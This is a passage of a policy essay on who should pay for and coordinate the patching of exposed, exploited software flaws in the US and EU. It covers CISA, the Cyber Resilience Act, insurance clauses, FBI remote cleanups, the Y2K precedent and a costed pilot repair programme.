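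In June, associations of state and local governments asked the Senate for $300 million for one year, about the same as the programme's previous annual average. If the 80% share for local governments were divided equally among the roughly 90,000 in the United States, each would get about $2,700, which might pay for a few days of a technician's time. The money would do more good if states gave it to the places with the worst exposed flaws.

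The government has also withdrawn funding from a service that many small organisations relied on. The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center gave free monitoring and other security help to 18,000 public bodies and infrastructure operators, including hospitals, schools and utilities. *Warner Raises Alarm on CISA Workforce and Budget Cuts* (2026), from Sen. Mark Warner's office, reports that the Department of Homeland Security stopped funding the centre and barred grant recipients from spending federal grants on membership. Warner has introduced a bill to restore the funding.

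Most of the remaining funding therefore goes towards finding flaws, writing patches and maintaining shared code, with much less for installing patches at organisations that can't do it themselves.

### Making software companies and owners pay

The European Union has gone furthest in moving costs to makers. Its Cyber Resilience Act covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. They must send a final report within 14 days of having a fix. These duties also apply to products already on the market.

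The more expensive duties begin on 11 December 2027. Makers must then provide free security updates throughout a support period, which must normally last at least five years. Where practical, products must install those updates automatically unless the user opts out. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Automatic updates make this more useful than a duty only to write patches, because organisations fix software much faster when it updates itself. But the duty to supply updates generally covers only products that reach the market from that date. A manufacturer could sell a router in November 2027 and stop updating it a year later. The act also excludes medical devices, which have their own EU rules, and volunteers who don't sell their software.

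The reporting duties also create a security risk. In 2023, more than 50 security experts signed an open letter warning that governments would build up lists of exploited flaws that had no patch. Spies could misuse the lists, and hackers could steal them. The risk is greater because many officials may see a report, although attackers already know about any flaw that a maker has to report.

The EU is also changing its liability rules. A revised directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and lets people claim compensation if a defect injures them, damages their property or destroys their personal data. A missing security update can count as a defect if supplying it was within the maker's control. Courts can reduce the compensation if the victim neglected to install an update. The rules let only individuals claim, so they don't cover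 a clinic that loses a week's income.

In the United States, the Biden administration proposed in 2023 to make software companies liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions. Congress has not passed such a law. Reasonable precautions are hard to define when every large program has flaws. Liability for software makers would also do little to get existing patches installed. When attackers stole data from Equifax through a flaw that already had a patch, Equifax bore the cost, agreeing in 2019 to pay at least $575 million to settle claims.

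The government could use its purchasing power sooner. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a 2026 strategy from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, proposes minimum security requirements for software that federal agencies and their contractors buy. The requirements would take effect six months after officials agree on them. Software makers that sell the same product to all their customers would probably improve it for everyone.

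Insurers can directly pressure owners to patch. Chubb, for example, offers a policy clause that gives customers 45 days to install a patch after a flaw appears in the National Vulnerability Database. After that, the customer bears a share of any loss the flaw causes, and the share rises after 90, 180 and 365 days. Such a clause would affect many customers, since organisations fully fix only about one in eight KEV cases within 45 days, according to Verizon's figures.

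An insurer still cares mainly about the claims it will have to pay. In the invented example, the clinic's insurer would count the clinic's $30,000 and ignore the laboratory's, unless the laboratory could sue. Small organisations may also drop their insurance if patching becomes a condition. Credit ratings matter only to organisations that borrow from investors. Moody's changed its outlook for Equifax to negative in 2019 because of the breach, and other finance directors probably noticed, but a family doctor has no credit rating.

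### Who could coordinate a national effort

CISA is the obvious candidate to coordinate in the United States. It keeps the KEV catalog, sets patching deadlines for federal agencies and scans other organisations' networks for free on request. It can also subpoena internet providers to identify customers whose vulnerable systems affect critical infrastructure.

But Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reports that CISA had lost about a third of its workforce since the start of 2025. The president's budget for the next year proposed cutting up to $707 million and 766 more jobs. In June 2026, five of the agency's ten regional directors were serving only in an acting role, according to Warner's office. Their regional teams are the ones that would have to visit a water company or a county hospital.

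CISA has since started to rebuild. In September, about 250 prospective employees were waiting for clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). The agency had gone nearly 22 months without a permanent director when President Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, the security chief of the data company Palantir, in November. At his confirmation hearing, LoSapio gave only general answers about how he would restore the agency, according to Geller (2026, *Trump’s CISA director pick ducks questions about budget, staffing, priorities*). Two senators, one from each party, planned to hold up his appointment because of remarks he made about the 2021 attack on the Capitol (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Wyden, Tillis plan holds on Trump’s CISA nominee after Jan. 6 remarks*).

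In July 2026 the White House gave the Treasury part of the coordinating role by launching Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for flaws that people find with AI. The Treasury houses it, with support from CISA, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Gold Eagle is supposed to stop several organisations from scanning the same software, check and prioritise reports, remove duplicates, and pass confirmed flaws to the people who can fix them. It uses an existing reporting platform at Carnegie Mellon University. The White House (2026) said the system would rely on the government's "existing authorities and resources", so the launch included no new budget for repairs.

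Gold Eagle could save maintainers a lot of time if it filters out bad and repeated reports. It can't order a company to fix anything, and at its launch the government had not said which agency would run it from day to day, as SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) notes. Two weeks later, the government still had not issued guidance on how companies could take part or how officials would set priorities, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). Experts interviewed for Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) thought the government had promised too much but saw some value in help deciding what to patch first.

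Companies also need legal protection before they share details of their weaknesses. A 2015 law protects them from some lawsuits and competition claims when they exchange information about cyber threats. Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) advises companies that join Gold Eagle to check whether the law covers them, and to consider contracts if it doesn't. Congress has extended the law for short periods, most recently until 11 December 2026. Banks, utilities and other industries want the protections to last through 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has insisted that any long renewal include a provision on free speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

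Even the numbering of flaws has depended on one government contract. On 15 April 2025 MITRE, the non-profit that runs the CVE Program for CISA, warned that the programme's funding would run out the next day. CISA extended the contract by 11 months at the last moment. The programme has continued past that extension and has issued a record number of CVEs in 2026, but the warning led some of its board members to set up a foundation to look for more stable funding. A month after the warning, the EU's cybersecurity agency opened a vulnerability database. A second database is a useful backup if the CVE Program collapses, as long as both keep using the same number for the same flaw.

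CSIS proposes a much larger joint effort, in which the government and a coalition of technology companies would find and patch the most important flaws, ideally within a few months. The companies would help open-source projects, small businesses and local utilities with tools, money and experts. Congress would require organisations to look for and patch flaws, or at least give them strong incentives to do so, and would pay for the work in sectors that can't afford it. Google's charitable arm funded the strategy, and Google would be an obvious member of the coalition.

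The strategy identifies the right gaps, but it includes no cost estimate or plan for dividing the bill among the companies. A few months is also much too short for most hospitals and utilities. The proposal for a new federally funded research centre is more practical. The centre would keep records of breaches, remove names and publish trends every quarter. Those records could show how many break-ins used old flaws, which would help officials decide how much of the backlog is worth clearing.

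Other governments and some US states could act without the federal government. California announced an AI Cyber Defense Program in August 2026 to find vulnerabilities and strengthen networks in state systems and critical infrastructure. In Europe, national cybersecurity agencies already warn owners about exposed machines. Many of these agencies use free daily reports from the Shadowserver Foundation, the non-profit whose honeypots recorded attempts to exploit old flaws.

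### Cleaning machines without the owner's consent

Warning owners doesn't help if they don't read the warnings. In a few serious cases, American courts have let the FBI remotely remove an attacker's software from infected machines without asking the owners first.

In April 2021 the FBI removed back doors that remained on hundreds of Microsoft Exchange email servers in the United States. Many other owners had already cleaned their own servers. In an operation announced in January 2024, agents removed malicious software from hundreds of small routers that Chinese government hackers were using as relays. Most of the routers were too old to receive security updates. A year later, the FBI and French authorities announced that they had removed another Chinese-linked program, PlugX, from about 4,250 computers in the United States.

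These operations did very little to reduce the backlog. The FBI did not patch the Exchange servers, so attackers could get back in if the owners did nothing. The protection it gave the routers disappeared when someone restarted them. Using the same method to patch would mean changing the software on working machines, and an update that crashes one server in 500 could shut down a hospital system that the FBI didn't know was there.

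The searches also raise objections of principle. Owners usually learned of them only afterwards, and only if the FBI could find them. Since 2016, federal rules have allowed a single judge to approve searches of hacked computers in many districts at once, and civil liberties groups have warned that this gives one warrant too wide a reach. A government that can enter thousands of private machines to help their owners could use the same power to inspect what is on them. An American warrant also gives the FBI no authority over computers abroad.

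The method makes sense for a machine that is already infected and endangers others, when agents have tested the clean-up and the owner hasn't responded. It would be hard to justify for an old flaw that nobody is attacking. Japan has tried a milder approach that leaves the decision to the owner. Since 2019 a government research institute has tested internet-connected devices for easily guessed passwords and asked internet providers to warn the owners. Even this required a change in the law, because the tests involve logging in to other people's devices.

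### The Year 2000 precedent

Governments and companies have repaired old software on a very large scale once before, because many programs stored only the last two digits of the year and could mistake 2000 for 1900. Most owners paid for their own repairs. The US Commerce Department estimated that American organisations would spend about $100 billion, including about $8.5 billion by the federal government.

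President Clinton set up a council to coordinate the work in February 1998 and chose John Koskinen, a former White House budget official, to lead it. Koskinen had a small staff and could not order private companies to do anything, so he worked through industry groups, which surveyed their members and published their progress. That October, Congress passed the Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act, which made it harder to use companies' honest statements about their readiness against them in court and gave them some protection from competition law when they shared information. A 1999 law gave companies time to fix a problem before a customer could sue.

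The Y2K repairs forced many organisations to list their systems for the first time, work that Equifax later neglected before its breach. They also showed that a coordinator with little power can be useful if companies already have a strong reason to act. But that reason came from a deadline everyone knew. A chief executive who postponed the work in 1998 could expect to answer for it in January 2000. Dash compares this with AI and points out that organisations now know neither the deadline nor which of their systems have the fault.

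There was also no adversary, so a programmer who fixed a date in 1999 didn't have to worry that somebody would look for a different mistake the next day. The repairs could be finished, whereas new security flaws keep being found, and Microsoft alone fixed more than a thousand in November 2026. The date problem also harmed mainly the owner of the faulty program, its customers and its trading partners, because it couldn't spread across a network as WannaCry did.

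It isn't clear how much of the $100 billion was necessary. Some countries, including Italy and Russia, started late and spent much less, yet had few serious failures. They may have benefited from repairs that American software makers had already paid for, and they relied less on computers. Still, their experience suggests that not every repair prevented a disaster. The precedent supports having a named coordinator and legal protection for sharing information, but it offers little support for trying to fix everything.

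### The smallest programme worth funding

The evidence supports starting with internet-facing machines that have a flaw attackers are known to use, or that no longer receive security updates. Outsiders can find many of these machines by scanning, owners usually have only a few of them, and attackers can reach them directly. A programme could tell the owners, help those who lack staff, and scan again to check whether the flaw is gone.

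Warnings alone have some effect. After Heartbleed, a team led by the computer scientist Zakir Durumeric emailed some of the operators whose servers were still vulnerable and left others as a comparison group. About 40% of those who got the email patched within eight days, compared with 27% of the others. In 2023, CISA sent 1,754 warnings about flaws that ransomware gangs use, and owners patched, protected or disconnected 852 of the vulnerable devices. Some of those owners would have acted without a warning, but CISA had no comparison group to show how many.

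The remaining owners need hands-on help. Suppose a programme takes on 10,000 hospitals, water companies and local governments, each with ten affected machines, and each repair takes ten hours at $150 an hour. The repairs would cost $15,000 per organisation and $150 million in total, half of what state and local governments requested for one year. Scanning, administration and replacement equipment would be extra.

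Whether this is good value depends on how many break-ins it prevents. If one organisation in ten has a break-in each year, each break-in does $1 million of damage, and patching prevents 9% of them, the repairs save an average of $9,000 per organisation a year. They would pay for themselves in a little under two years if the organisations kept up with new patches. Organisations with exposed, exploited flaws are probably in more danger than average, so their repairs might pay for themselves sooner. Helping to fix every old flaw on internal machines as well would cost many times more, and attackers have shown little interest in most of those flaws.

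In the United States, CISA could supply the list of flaws, the scans and the warnings. States could hire the technicians, since they know their local governments and have run grants before. Congress would need to renew the grant programme with new money and reserve part of it for repairs. States would pay for a repair only after a second scan. AI companies could give technicians access to their models and pay open-source maintainers to handle reports. They shouldn't choose which flaws get priority, because they have an interest in showing off the ones their models found. In other countries, the national cybersecurity agency could do the same work with Shadowserver's data.

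A foundation could start with a pilot without waiting for Congress. Repairs for 500 organisations at $15,000 each would cost $7.5 million and show whether the labour estimates are realistic, but the pilot would be too small to measure any effect on break-ins. The full programme could measure that effect by helping 5,000 randomly chosen organisations in the first year and the other 5,000 in the second. It would have a good chance of detecting a fall in break-ins of about 16% or more. A 9% fall would probably be too small to detect, so the organisers should also count how many exploited flaws are still open in each group after 90 days.
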